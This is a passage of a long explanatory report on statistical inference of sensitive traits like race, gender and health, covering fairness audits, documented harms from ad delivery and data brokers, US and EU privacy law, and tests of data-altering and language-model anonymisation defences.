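People who hide a sensitive attribute often do so because they expect discrimination. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who withhold their gender when applying to fields dominated by the opposite sex. This may well protect each applicant, but if they all do it, no one can show that an employer rejects women more often, and the employer can still use proxies for gender to screen women out. Estimating the attribute makes it possible to compare rejection rates again, but the employer or lender then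 has a guess about every applicant on file, which is what the applicants wanted to avoid.

The conflict is less severe than it looks, because a test needs only group totals, not the individual labels needed for decisions about people. An auditor can calculate the probabilities, publish the gap and delete the file without showing it to those who make the lending decisions. Asking a sample of applicants their race after the lender has made its decisions would be better still. Even a modest sample would provide the missing comparison within neighbourhoods, though the people who agreed to answer might not be typical.

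### Fewer tests in the United States

These estimates are best at finding *disparate impact*, in which a policy that looks neutral does more harm to one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The US government has recently lost interest in this kind of discrimination. In April 2026 the CFPB issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that ended liability for disparate impact under the main federal law against discrimination in lending. It took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence, for example an incriminating email, can be found without estimating anyone's race.

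The CFPB says that the law never provided for disparate impact claims and that the new rule makes lenders' obligations clearer. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies that this contradicts 50 years of decisions by Congress, the courts and the bureau itself, and that the old wording had stood largely unchanged since 1977. Opponents are challenging the rule, according to Ncontracts, a compliance software company.

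Lenders still have some reason to test themselves. Disparate impact claims survive under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws, including new New Jersey regulations that apply to lending in general (LexBlog, 2026). But mortgage lenders already collect applicants' race, so they depend on estimates least. The federal change matters most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans, where lenders generally may not ask about race and an estimate is often the only evidence available.

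The government is also collecting less data on race directly. A 2010 law requires lenders to report on their loans to small businesses, including whether women or minorities own the business. A 2023 rule would have applied to about 1,700 banks, thrifts and credit unions. According to the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for fair lending, the 2026 version exempts any lender that makes fewer than 1,000 such loans a year and covers only 181 of these institutions. Anyone who wants to know how the others treat minority-owned businesses will have to rely on estimates.

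## Harms on record and the legal limits on inference

Meta had faced complaints about inferring users' "ethnic affinity" before it estimated race to check its housing ads for bias. Facebook did not ask users for their race, but by 2016 it sorted many of them by this affinity, based on the pages and posts they engaged with. That year two ProPublica reporters, Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr., bought a housing ad and told Facebook to hide it from anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although American law has banned racial preferences in housing ads since 1968.

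In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination. The charge covered the targeting options Facebook gave advertisers and its own delivery software, which HUD alleged would keep an ad from some groups even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. The Justice Department took over the case and settled it in June 2022. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed, and withdrew a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. No court ruled on the allegations, so the best evidence about delivery comes from outside researchers.

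### Who gets to see an ad

Ad delivery software can favour one race without inferring anyone's race if it predicts clicks from behaviour that is an unintended proxy for race. Suppose 5,000 people from group A and 5,000 from group B are eligible to see an ad for a house, and the budget covers 4,000 of them. The software has learned that people who follow home-improvement pages are more likely to click, so it shows them the ad first. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B follow such pages, the ad reaches 3,000 people from A and 1,000 from B.

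Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in *Discrimination through optimization* by buying Facebook ads for different jobs with the same target audience. The audience the ads reached was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers uploaded North Carolina voter lists, which record race. They took White voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so they could infer viewers' race from Facebook's figures on where viewers lived.

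Viewers' clicks could have caused some of the skew, so the researchers also ran ads with images so transparent that people saw only a blank space, though software could still read them. Facebook still delivered the stereotypically male images to more men. This suggests that its software was using the image itself to predict who would be interested.

Ad prices, as well as prejudice about who wants which job, can reduce the number of women who see a job ad. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an ad for science and technology careers that was meant to be gender-neutral, and found that fewer women than men saw it. Young women are more expensive to reach because advertisers compete harder for their attention, so software that minimised costs showed the ad to more men. A rule against guessing gender would not have helped the women who missed the ad, because the software was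 responding to price.

Differences in qualifications could also explain why some groups see more of certain job ads. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, such as driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so automated delivery does not inevitably produce it.

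These audits are stronger evidence than the settlement because the researchers controlled the ads and others can repeat the tests. The audits show who saw an ad, but they don't show who missed out on a home or a job as a result.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the software Meta built for the settlement made audiences more balanced, but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement's terms would also let Meta close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to anyone new.

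### Labels for sale

Data brokers compile and sell profiles of people they usually have no dealings with. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine brokers to explain their business and published its findings in *Data Brokers* (2014). Some sold lists of people labelled "Expectant Parent" or "Diabetes Interest". Two other categories, "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", contained high concentrations of Black and Latino people on low incomes.

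The brokers supplied this information themselves, so there is little doubt that they sold these labels. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the FTC mostly described what buyers *could* do. For example, a motorcycle dealer might send discounts to people labelled "Biker Enthusiasts", while an insurer might take the same label as a sign of risky behaviour.

In 2024 the FTC brought several cases against companies that inferred sensitive traits from phone location data. It alleged that InMarket sorted people into nearly 2,000 lists, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". It accused Gravy Analytics of selling information about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views, derived from where they had been. It also alleged that Mobilewalla had analysed the racial backgrounds of people at the protests after police killed George Floyd. All three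 companies settled, so no court tested the allegations.

From 2017 Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour, based on social and demographic criteria, and sold the results for targeted advertising. One man discovered that the company had given him a high affinity for a particular party, a guess it made from population patterns without needing to know how he had voted. The company had not passed this on to anyone, but he found the label insulting and sued for €1,000. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that breaking data protection law does not automatically entitle someone to compensation, but that people can claim for emotional harm without having to show that it was serious.

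A more severe harm occurred in the United States. In July 2021 *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, obtained commercially available app data and identified a phone regularly used for Grindr, a dating app for gay men. It matched the phone's movements to the homes and workplace of a senior official of the US Catholic bishops' conference, who resigned shortly before the site published its report. The link between the data and the harm is unusually clear in this case, but the site traced one particular phone, so the case provides little evidence about the harm done by statistical guesses.

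### The Dutch warning about debt collectors

On 29 October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned about debt collectors' growing use of AI, after examining a sample of agencies. According to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026), a news agency report, the agencies use AI to estimate how likely they are to recover a debt and to search registers and the internet for information about debtors, including bank details and social media activity. Drimble's *Incassobureaus zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026), a summary of a newspaper article, adds that software uses people's place of residence, credit score and payment history to decide whom staff should contact first.

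The authority spoke of possible risks of mistaken decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment, but did not announce finding any victims. The concern is reasonable, because where someone lives can be a proxy for their ethnic origin as well as their income. Two people with identical debts and payment records could then be treated differently because of their neighbours. Being ranked as unlikely to pay could help or harm someone, since they might get fewer calls or might miss the offer of a payment plan.

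The Dutch government had already acknowledged such risks in 2024. In a parliamentary answer published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette, it did not judge whether Intrum, a large agency, was complying with the law, and left that to the company's own data protection officer and the authority.

The authority says that important decisions must involve a human employee who can account for the outcome. This reflects Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a score that a debt collector buys.

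Breaking these rules can be expensive. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the authority also found Uber had told people too little about profiling. The rules enforced in this case also apply to inferred demographics, though the case was not about them.

### A famous story and a missing number

The best-known story about this kind of inference is poorly documented. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times Magazine* that the American retailer Target could predict pregnancy from purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion. A father near Minneapolis reportedly complained that Target was sending baby coupons to his teenage daughter, but later apologised because she was pregnant.

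A Target statistician described the prediction system to Duhigg, so it probably existed. But the story about the father came from an unnamed employee, and nobody has published the family's account or any record showing that the system chose those coupons. Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that the system was accurate, since a shop that sends baby coupons to thousands of women will reach some pregnant teenagers by chance. The example persists in policy debates. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, uses a similar hypothetical case of someone whose shopping suggests a pregnancy she does not yet know about.

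Better-documented cases don't show how common the harm is either. Regulators investigate a few large companies, often after journalists or researchers have done the early work. A person turned down for a flat may know about the rejection but not the guess behind it, and someone who was never shown an ad doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The count of known cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the total. It could be large, given how many people these companies profile, but the number of profiles is a poor estimate of the number of people harmed because most labels probably lead to nothing worse than an irrelevant ad.

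### When a guess becomes sensitive data

The GDPR bans the processing of *special category data* unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This category includes data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also includes data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

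In August 2022 the Court of Justice decided that these protections extend to facts that can be inferred. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of this information online, including the names of spouses and partners. Names are not on the GDPR's list of special categories, but a partner's first name usually shows whether a couple are of the same sex. The Court held that these names are special category data because they can reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

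The Court said in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else, so uncertainty alone doesn't exempt a company's guess from the rules.

If a broker labels a man "probably gay", the label is protected even if he is straight. A law that protected only true facts would leave out the people whom Zaman and Garimella call misattributed.

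It is much less clear when the clues themselves become sensitive, and the Court has not said how strong a clue has to be. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, observes that it is hard to say which data can reveal a sensitive trait when AI can make almost anything relevant. A surname is some evidence of ethnic origin, and liking a pop star is weak evidence of sexual orientation. If every such clue counted, companies would need explicit consent or another exception for nearly everything they held, but a rule limited to near-certain clues would let an adversary combine weak ones.

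A similar problem arises in deciding which data are truly anonymous and so exempt from the GDPR. Guidance from EU data protection authorities in 2014 set three tests: whether anyone can single out a person, link their records, or infer an attribute with significant probability. Zaman and Garimella argue that chat logs stripped of names and self-descriptions remain personal data, because a language model can still infer facts about their writers. Their results support this, but under a strict reading of the inference test, useful statistics would also count as personal data. The table of dental hygienists' earnings would fail the test for Ruth, even if she had never taken part.

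### Bans on particular uses

The EU's Digital Services Act also bans some uses of inferred traits. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user consents. They also may not show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

The ban covers proxies in at least some cases. Membership of a political or religious group can be as revealing as a direct answer, and LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the groups they had joined. It disabled that option in the EU in June 2024, after civil society organisations complained and the European Commission asked questions. But the ban applies only to online platforms, which host and publish users' content, and not to every website that carries ads. It also does not stop a company from using the same guess to set a price or reject an application.

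Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI that categorises individuals by their biometric data, such as their face or voice, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions, including some for law enforcement. The ban does not cover inferring age or gender, so companies can still estimate age from a selfie. It also does not cover inferences from likes, chats or addresses.

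Someone who uses an AI agent to investigate a former partner may fall outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. Other laws, such as those on stalking, may still apply. Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits such agents will give governments and others unprecedented power over people's privacy and speech.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would have come close to reversing the ruling on Lithuanian officials by limiting special protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that this would have protected a statement such as "I am Muslim" but not a record of visits to a political website. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* notes that characteristics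 deduced by profiling would no longer have automatically qualified for special protection.

The Ada Lovelace Institute gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices one of them regularly visiting a clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, the company could have stored its guess about the employee's health without special protection and used it in promotion decisions. The Digital Services Act uses the GDPR's definition of special category data, so its ban on ads targeted using such data would have narrowed too.

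The Commission deleted the change before publishing the proposal later that month. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls the change the most controversial part of the leaked version. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, quotes Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, as saying she was "quite relieved" that it was dropped.

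Other parts of the package could still affect inference. The Commission wants a new exception that would let companies process special category data while developing and running AI. According to a 2026 note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the exception should apply only where a company does not aim to use such data but some remain anyway. A company that set out to guess people's religion could not rely on it. But a developer could train a general-purpose model on text that happened to mention people's religions, and another company could later use that model to make such guesses. The second company would still need its own legal basis.

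The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 to make it clearer that companies may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft by the member states dropped this change, though EDRi still sees dangers in the rest.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position. On 17 November, the German news site Netzpolitik's page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the package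 as a proposal. The GDPR's rules on inferred traits therefore remained unchanged in early December.

The changes to the AI Act, a separate part of the package, moved faster. EU institutions reached a deal on 6 May 2026, and member states' representatives confirmed it a week later. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists changes to the rules on AI literacy, conformity assessments, test environments and high-risk systems, but not to the ban on biometric categorisation. As originally proposed, this part would also let companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. That would help anyone who needs to know people's race to check whether a system treats them equally.

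### Rules in American states

California's privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, published an opinion that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even when the business produced them itself from public records. A business does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm it used to make the inference. The rule also does not cover inferences made for other purposes, such as working out a full postcode to deliver a parcel.

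People can find out what a business has inferred about them more easily than they can have it deleted. California's general right to deletion covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which arguably excludes the business's own inferences. The rules for data brokers are stronger. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests that Californians submit through a single state website, and the regulations require them to delete inferences too.

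Colorado's rules, in force since 2023, address sensitive guesses more directly. They define a "sensitive data inference" as one that a business uses to indicate someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation or citizenship. A record of someone's movements becomes such an inference when, for example, a business uses a visit to a mosque to indicate the visitor's religion. The business then generally needs consent. A narrow exception applies to adults and teenagers if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the business keeps the inference to itself and deletes it within 24 hours.

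This test avoids much of the uncertainty in EU law because it depends on what a business does with the data rather than on what someone could deduce from it. But it offers little protection until a business makes the inference, and an outsider may never learn that it has.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, also from 2023, covers health information that a business infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. The state attorney general's office illustrated this with a retailer that assigns shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases, so the Minneapolis story has influenced the law whether or not it is accurate.

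### Weaker rules for age, gender and income

Many of the guesses that companies make most often fall outside the strictest rules:

| Guessed attribute | Special category under GDPR | EU ban on profiled ads | EU ban on guessing from biometrics | Sensitive inference in Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
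| Political opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| Age | No | Minors only | No | No |
| Income | No | No | No | No |

A company that labels Sarah "female" because she reads about gardening still has obligations under the GDPR. It needs a legal basis, which can be its own "legitimate interests" rather than her consent. It must tell her about the profiling, stop using her data for direct marketing if she objects, and limit itself to the data it needs. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that a French railway company could not make customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" to buy a ticket, because it did not need to know their gender identity to provide the journey.

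Discrimination law fills part of the gap. It often forbids employers to reject people because of their age or gender, whether the employer asked for that information or guessed it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are not binding, found in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by gender. Income has less protection than age or gender, since lenders and shops have many lawful reasons to treat rich and poor customers differently. But a guess about income can do more harm than a guess about religion if a landlord acts on it.

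### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) proposed a way to close this gap in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argued that people have much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. The right to correct errors is of little use against a prediction or an opinion, because the person can't prove it false. Their proposal would apply to "high-risk" inferences, those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Protection would therefore depend on the risk an inference creates rather than on whether the attribute is on a list.

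Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

A person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. A Dutch debt collector, for instance, would have to explain why it is acceptable to judge someone's finances from their social media activity, why the result should affect how the collector treats them, and how often its predictions are right.

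Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets, a conflict Wachter and Mittelstadt anticipated. California's compromise of disclosing the inference but not the algorithm would not be enough, because reliability depends on the method. Disclosing the method confidentially to a regulator could solve much of this problem, but the person affected would have to trust the regulator's judgement.

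The reliability test would also require companies to collect more of the sensitive data that the law is meant to limit. To show that it guesses religion accurately, a company has to know the true religion of some of the people it tests. Using a volunteer sample would be less intrusive, but the sample might not be representative.

Accuracy also does not protect people from exposure. A perfectly reliable system for identifying gay people would pass the third test and be far more dangerous than an unreliable one. The proposal could stop it only through the first two tests, which depend on what a regulator or court considers "acceptable". That standard is vague, though no vaguer than the fairness and reasonableness standards courts apply in other areas of law. A harder problem is that regulators may not be able to review enough systems for the standard to matter.

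Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that lists of sensitive data are unworkable, because inference can turn almost any data into sensitive data. He would regulate according to harm and risk instead. This supports Wachter and Mittelstadt's focus on risk, but it gives up the main advantage of a list, that a company can check in advance whether an attribute is on it. Keeping the list as a minimum and adding a duty to justify other high-risk guesses would preserve this advantage. The duty would apply to a landlord's software that guessed income from a postcode, but not to a garden centre's guess that a customer named Sarah is a woman.

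## Tests of defences that change the data before it is shared

Legal limits protect people only when someone enforces them. People can also protect themselves by altering what they share, so that guesses about them are more often wrong. The first tools changed lists of ratings, and newer ones rewrite text. To judge any of these tools, a reader needs to know whom the user has to trust, how strong an adversary the designers tested it against, and whether it still works when an adversary combines many posts or ratings.

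### Adding films to hide gender

*BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a film recommendation service could infer users' gender from their ratings alone. The paper's defence, also called BlurMe, adds ratings that are typical of the opposite gender. It trains a logistic regression on users who state their gender, then ranks films by how strongly they indicate that a user is a man or a woman. A man who has rated 100 films might have ratings added for the ten films that most strongly indicate a woman. Each added rating can be the film's average score.

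Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), in *BlurM(or)e*, re-examined BlurMe on a million ratings by 6,040 people. In the original test, adding 10% more ratings had cut a classifier's accuracy in predicting gender from 80.2% to 2.5%. Accuracy that low is poor protection because the data recorded only two genders, so an adversary who knew about BlurMe could reverse every guess and be right 97.5% of the time, more often than with the original data. BlurMe uses each user's gender to choose films typical of the opposite gender, so the added ratings reveal it.

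BlurMe was also easy to spot. It relied so heavily on a few films that one of them, *Persuasion*, got about ten times its original number of ratings. Strucks and colleagues' version spreads the additions over more films, so that none more than doubles its count, and deletes ratings from people who have at least 200. In their tests this cut accuracy from 76% to 19%. Their version is less conspicuous, but an adversary who detected it could reverse the guesses and be right 81% of the time. Strucks and colleagues suggest that it would be better to aim for 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss.

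They also found that BlurMe's effect depended on how the adversary prepared the data. Without rescaling, BlurMe cut the adversary's accuracy to 2%, but when they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, accuracy fell only from 81% to 70%. The defender can't control whether the adversary rescales. BlurMe may still have been protecting people in the rescaled test, because about 72% of the users were men, so 70% is slightly worse than calling everyone male.

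Studies disagree about whether changing the data makes recommendations worse. Strucks and colleagues found that the service predicted ratings slightly better after the changes. Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024) say in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* that BlurMe severely reduces recommendation accuracy. Both could be right, since predicting how someone would rate a film is a different task from picking films they would choose to watch.

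Escobedo and colleagues change only the profiles that best fit a gender stereotype. They score each film by

(share of men who watched it − share of women who watched it) ÷ the larger of the two shares

A film that 30% of men and 10% of women have watched scores 0.67. For women, the sign is reversed. The method doesn't alter the profiles of users with a below-average score. For other users, it removes stereotypical films, adds films typical of the other gender, or does both. The number of changes is at most a tenth of the length of the user's list, and films with more extreme scores are more likely to be added or removed. Escobedo and colleagues report that this reduced leakage while keeping recommendations about as accurate. Their adversary also learns from altered profiles. This is a harder test than the one used for BlurMe, because a classifier trained that way would learn to reverse BlurMe's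 changes.

### Choosing a disguise at random

*AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) is a defence that does not need the protected attribute as input. The software runs on the user's device, for example as a browser extension, but the user still has to trust it with their real ratings and with permission to post new ones in their name.

For each possible value of an attribute, such as each city where the user might live, AttriGuard first looks for the fewest changes to the user's ratings that would make a classifier predict that value. The software trains this classifier itself, using people who state their city. It changes one rating at a time, choosing whichever change moves the classifier's output furthest towards the intended value. Computer scientists had mostly studied this technique as a way to attack classifiers.

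The second step is to choose one of these disguises at random. With no limit on changes, the software would choose each city as often as it occurs among users who state theirs. The classifier's guess would then be unrelated to where the user really lives. But changing many ratings spoils the user's recommendations, so AttriGuard caps the average number of changes and gets as close to the target proportions as the cap allows. The chance of choosing a given disguise is

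target share ÷ (μ × number of ratings changed + λ)

where μ and λ are constants that make the chances add up to 1 and keep the average number of changes within the cap. Suppose there are only three cities and a user's real ratings already point to Leeds.

| City | Ratings to change | Target share | Chance with a cap of 1.4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| York | 4 | 30% | 19% |
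| Hull | 8 | 20% | 8% |

Meeting the target exactly would take 2.8 changes on average. The cap halves that number, but the classifier will guess Leeds 73% of the time, which is weak protection for someone who lives there.

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on 16,238 people who had rated an average of 23 apps each on Google Play and had lived in one of 25 cities. Without a defence, three ordinary classifiers picked the right city for 39% to 44% of people, compared with 10% for always naming the most common one. Changing an average of three or four ratings per person brought the accuracy of several attacks below 10%. BlurMe needed far more changes for the same effect, as did a form of local differential privacy, which is designed to hide every difference between users, not only those related to their city.

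### Adversaries that adapt

AttriGuard's changes are designed to fool its own classifier. They protect the user only if they also fool the adversary's classifier, which the defender can't check. An adversary may use a different kind of model or train on different people. Jia and Gong tested both cases and found that the changes still worked against other kinds of classifier. When the defender and adversary trained on entirely separate groups of people, the adversary's accuracy rose only from about 10% to just under 15%.

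Because Jia and Gong have published AttriGuard's code, an adversary can also run it on the profiles of people whose city is known and train a classifier on the altered profiles. They tried this with a neural network, which did no better than one trained on unaltered profiles. They also tried to clean the data by rebuilding each profile from 500 broad patterns of taste, which should remove ratings that don't fit those patterns. This attack started out only 27% accurate, but it lost accuracy more slowly than the others. When more than three changes were allowed, only one other attack did better.

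AttriGuard therefore passed its first tests, but its designers chose the attacks. In practice, someone can save a profile altered in 2018 and attack it with a model from 2026, when the defender can no longer change the saved copy. Three or four changes also leave most of a typical profile intact. A language model that reads the app names might infer where a user lives from an app for Chicago's trains, even if the altered ratings mislead an older classifier.

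The privacy funnel and local differential privacy avoid this arms race because they limit what the data reveal to any present or future adversary. AttriGuard gives up that guarantee so that it can change the data less. It also assumes that users publish their ratings only once, but users keep adding ratings. Jia and Gong acknowledge that an adversary could learn more from older versions of a profile. If the software changed the profile differently each time, the ratings that came and went would stand out as false.

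### Rewriting text until a model stops guessing

Text is harder to disguise because a clue can be a turn of phrase, and removing names and self-descriptions left Zaman and Garimella's chat logs revealing. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used the language models that make such guesses to prevent them:

1. One model reads the text, guesses the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used.
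2. Another model rewrites those passages and leaves the rest alone.
3. The first model reads the new version, and the process repeats until it can't infer anything or reaches a set number of rounds.

In an invented example, someone is about to post this:

> Just off nights on the ward, so I'm scraping ice off the ute half asleep before the school run.

The first model guesses that the writer works in a hospital, lives in Australia or New Zealand, and has children. It cites "ward", "ute" (a local word for a pickup truck) and "school run". The second model produces this:

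> Just finished a late shift, so I'm clearing ice off the car half asleep before the morning's errands.

A tool that looks for names and places would have found nothing to remove. The new version still shows that the writer works shifts somewhere cold. Another round of edits could remove the mention of ice too, but little of the story would be left.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 of the real Reddit profiles from their earlier study, using GPT-4 to guess the attributes, rewrite the text and act as the final adversary. They compared the method with a commercial redaction tool from Microsoft.

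| Text the adversary read | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| After commercial redaction | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of rewriting | 45.3% |
| After five rounds of rewriting | 41.6% |

Some of the remaining correct guesses are unavoidable. About 28% of the labels in these profiles concern the writer's sex, so tossing a coin for each would get about 14% of all the labels right. According to its own output, GPT-4 also relied more on stereotypes after the rewriting. For example, it might still guess that someone discussing shades of lipstick was a woman after the rewriter had removed every mention of the person's sex.

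The method was best at hiding precise facts. After three rounds, the adversary identified 1.3% of the cities, compared with 24.6% after redaction, but it still identified 46.1% of the countries.

After five rounds of rewriting, the adversary's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher when GPT-4 did not have the explanations from the first step than when it did.

Staab and colleagues asked 50 people how well altered versions of invented posts kept the original meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, posts scored 0.79 after one round of rewriting, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Redacted posts, in which asterisks replaced the deleted words, scored 0.47. Participants said they would use 88% of the posts rewritten three times, but only 37% of the redacted ones. Rewriting also protected privacy better than redaction did.

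The main problem for users is that to hide their attributes from readers, they have to trust OpenAI, which runs GPT-4, with the original text. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download, did almost as well, but it is too large for most home computers.

### Anonymisers that run at home

Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to do the whole job locally, so the user's text never has to leave their computer. In their method, SEAL, GPT-4o rewrites comments by 275 of the invented people in SynthPAI. The small model learns from these examples to rewrite text, infer attributes from it and judge how much of the meaning remains. Further training makes it more likely to produce versions that reveal less without being less useful.

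Kim and colleagues tested SEAL on comments by 25 other invented people, with GPT-4 as the adversary. SEAL cut the adversary's success rate from 62.5% to 39.1% after one round and to 26.3% after three. One round with GPT-4o in place of SEAL cut it to 43.4%. On 500 comments written to contain subtler clues, three rounds of SEAL cut the success rate from 84.6% to 50.5%.

The results behind these averages vary widely by attribute. On the first set of comments, three rounds cut the adversary's success at guessing location from 46% to under 1%, and occupation from 65% to 8%. But its success at guessing age rose from 41% to 46%. The score for preserving meaning, which GPT-4 also judged, fell to 0.67.

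Small models also tend to flag clues that aren't there. If the guessing model wrongly flags a remark about coffee as revealing the writer's income, the rewriter will delete the remark for no benefit, and over several rounds a lively post can become a bland summary. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, tried to prevent this with a method called RLAA, which adds a step where the model rates how well the text supports each alleged clue. Only the better-supported clues go to the rewriter, and the process stops when none are left. RLAA needs no special training and runs on a model small enough for an ordinary graphics card.

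The tests of RLAA used 525 invented conversations and 885 samples of real Reddit posts in which people had mentioned a health condition. The adversary was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model with 685 billion parameters. It also scored the quality of each rewritten text from 0 to 1, averaging its scores for how readable the text was, how well it kept the original meaning and whether it avoided adding false information.

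| Method | Inferred, conversations | Quality | Inferred, health posts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 44% | 1.00 | 49% | 1.00 |
| Staab's method, small model | 19% | 0.73 | 16% | 0.82 |
| RLAA, small model | 21% | 0.88 | 11% | 0.86 |
| SEAL, small model | 18% | 0.46 | 2% | 0.63 |
| Staab's method, DeepSeek | 21% | 0.83 | 17% | 0.91 |

On the conversations, Staab's method with a small model lowered quality by 27 points and correct guesses by 25 points. With the extra check, RLAA lowered quality by 12 points and correct guesses by 23. On the health posts, RLAA did better on both measures. Five people compared the two methods' versions of the conversations and preferred RLAA's 88% of the time.

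In a sample that people also assessed, the check passed on 95% of the genuine clues when the small model was Llama 3, but about 40% of the clues it passed on were not genuine. With Qwen2.5 as the small model, it missed 14% of the genuine clues, which would have stayed in the text.

SEAL's low quality scores should be treated with some caution. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, it scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on a similar scale after three rounds. Duan and colleagues argue that SEAL learned from several rounds of rewriting without learning when to stop. But they used a different judge from Kim and colleagues, and tested SEAL on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on. Their scores for meaning and readability also look swapped for SEAL, since they rate its text as keeping the meaning almost perfectly but barely readable, while Kim and colleagues found it highly readable. A swap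 would not affect the averages in the table. An independent team would need to test both methods on new text to settle which is better.

### Stronger adversaries and longer histories

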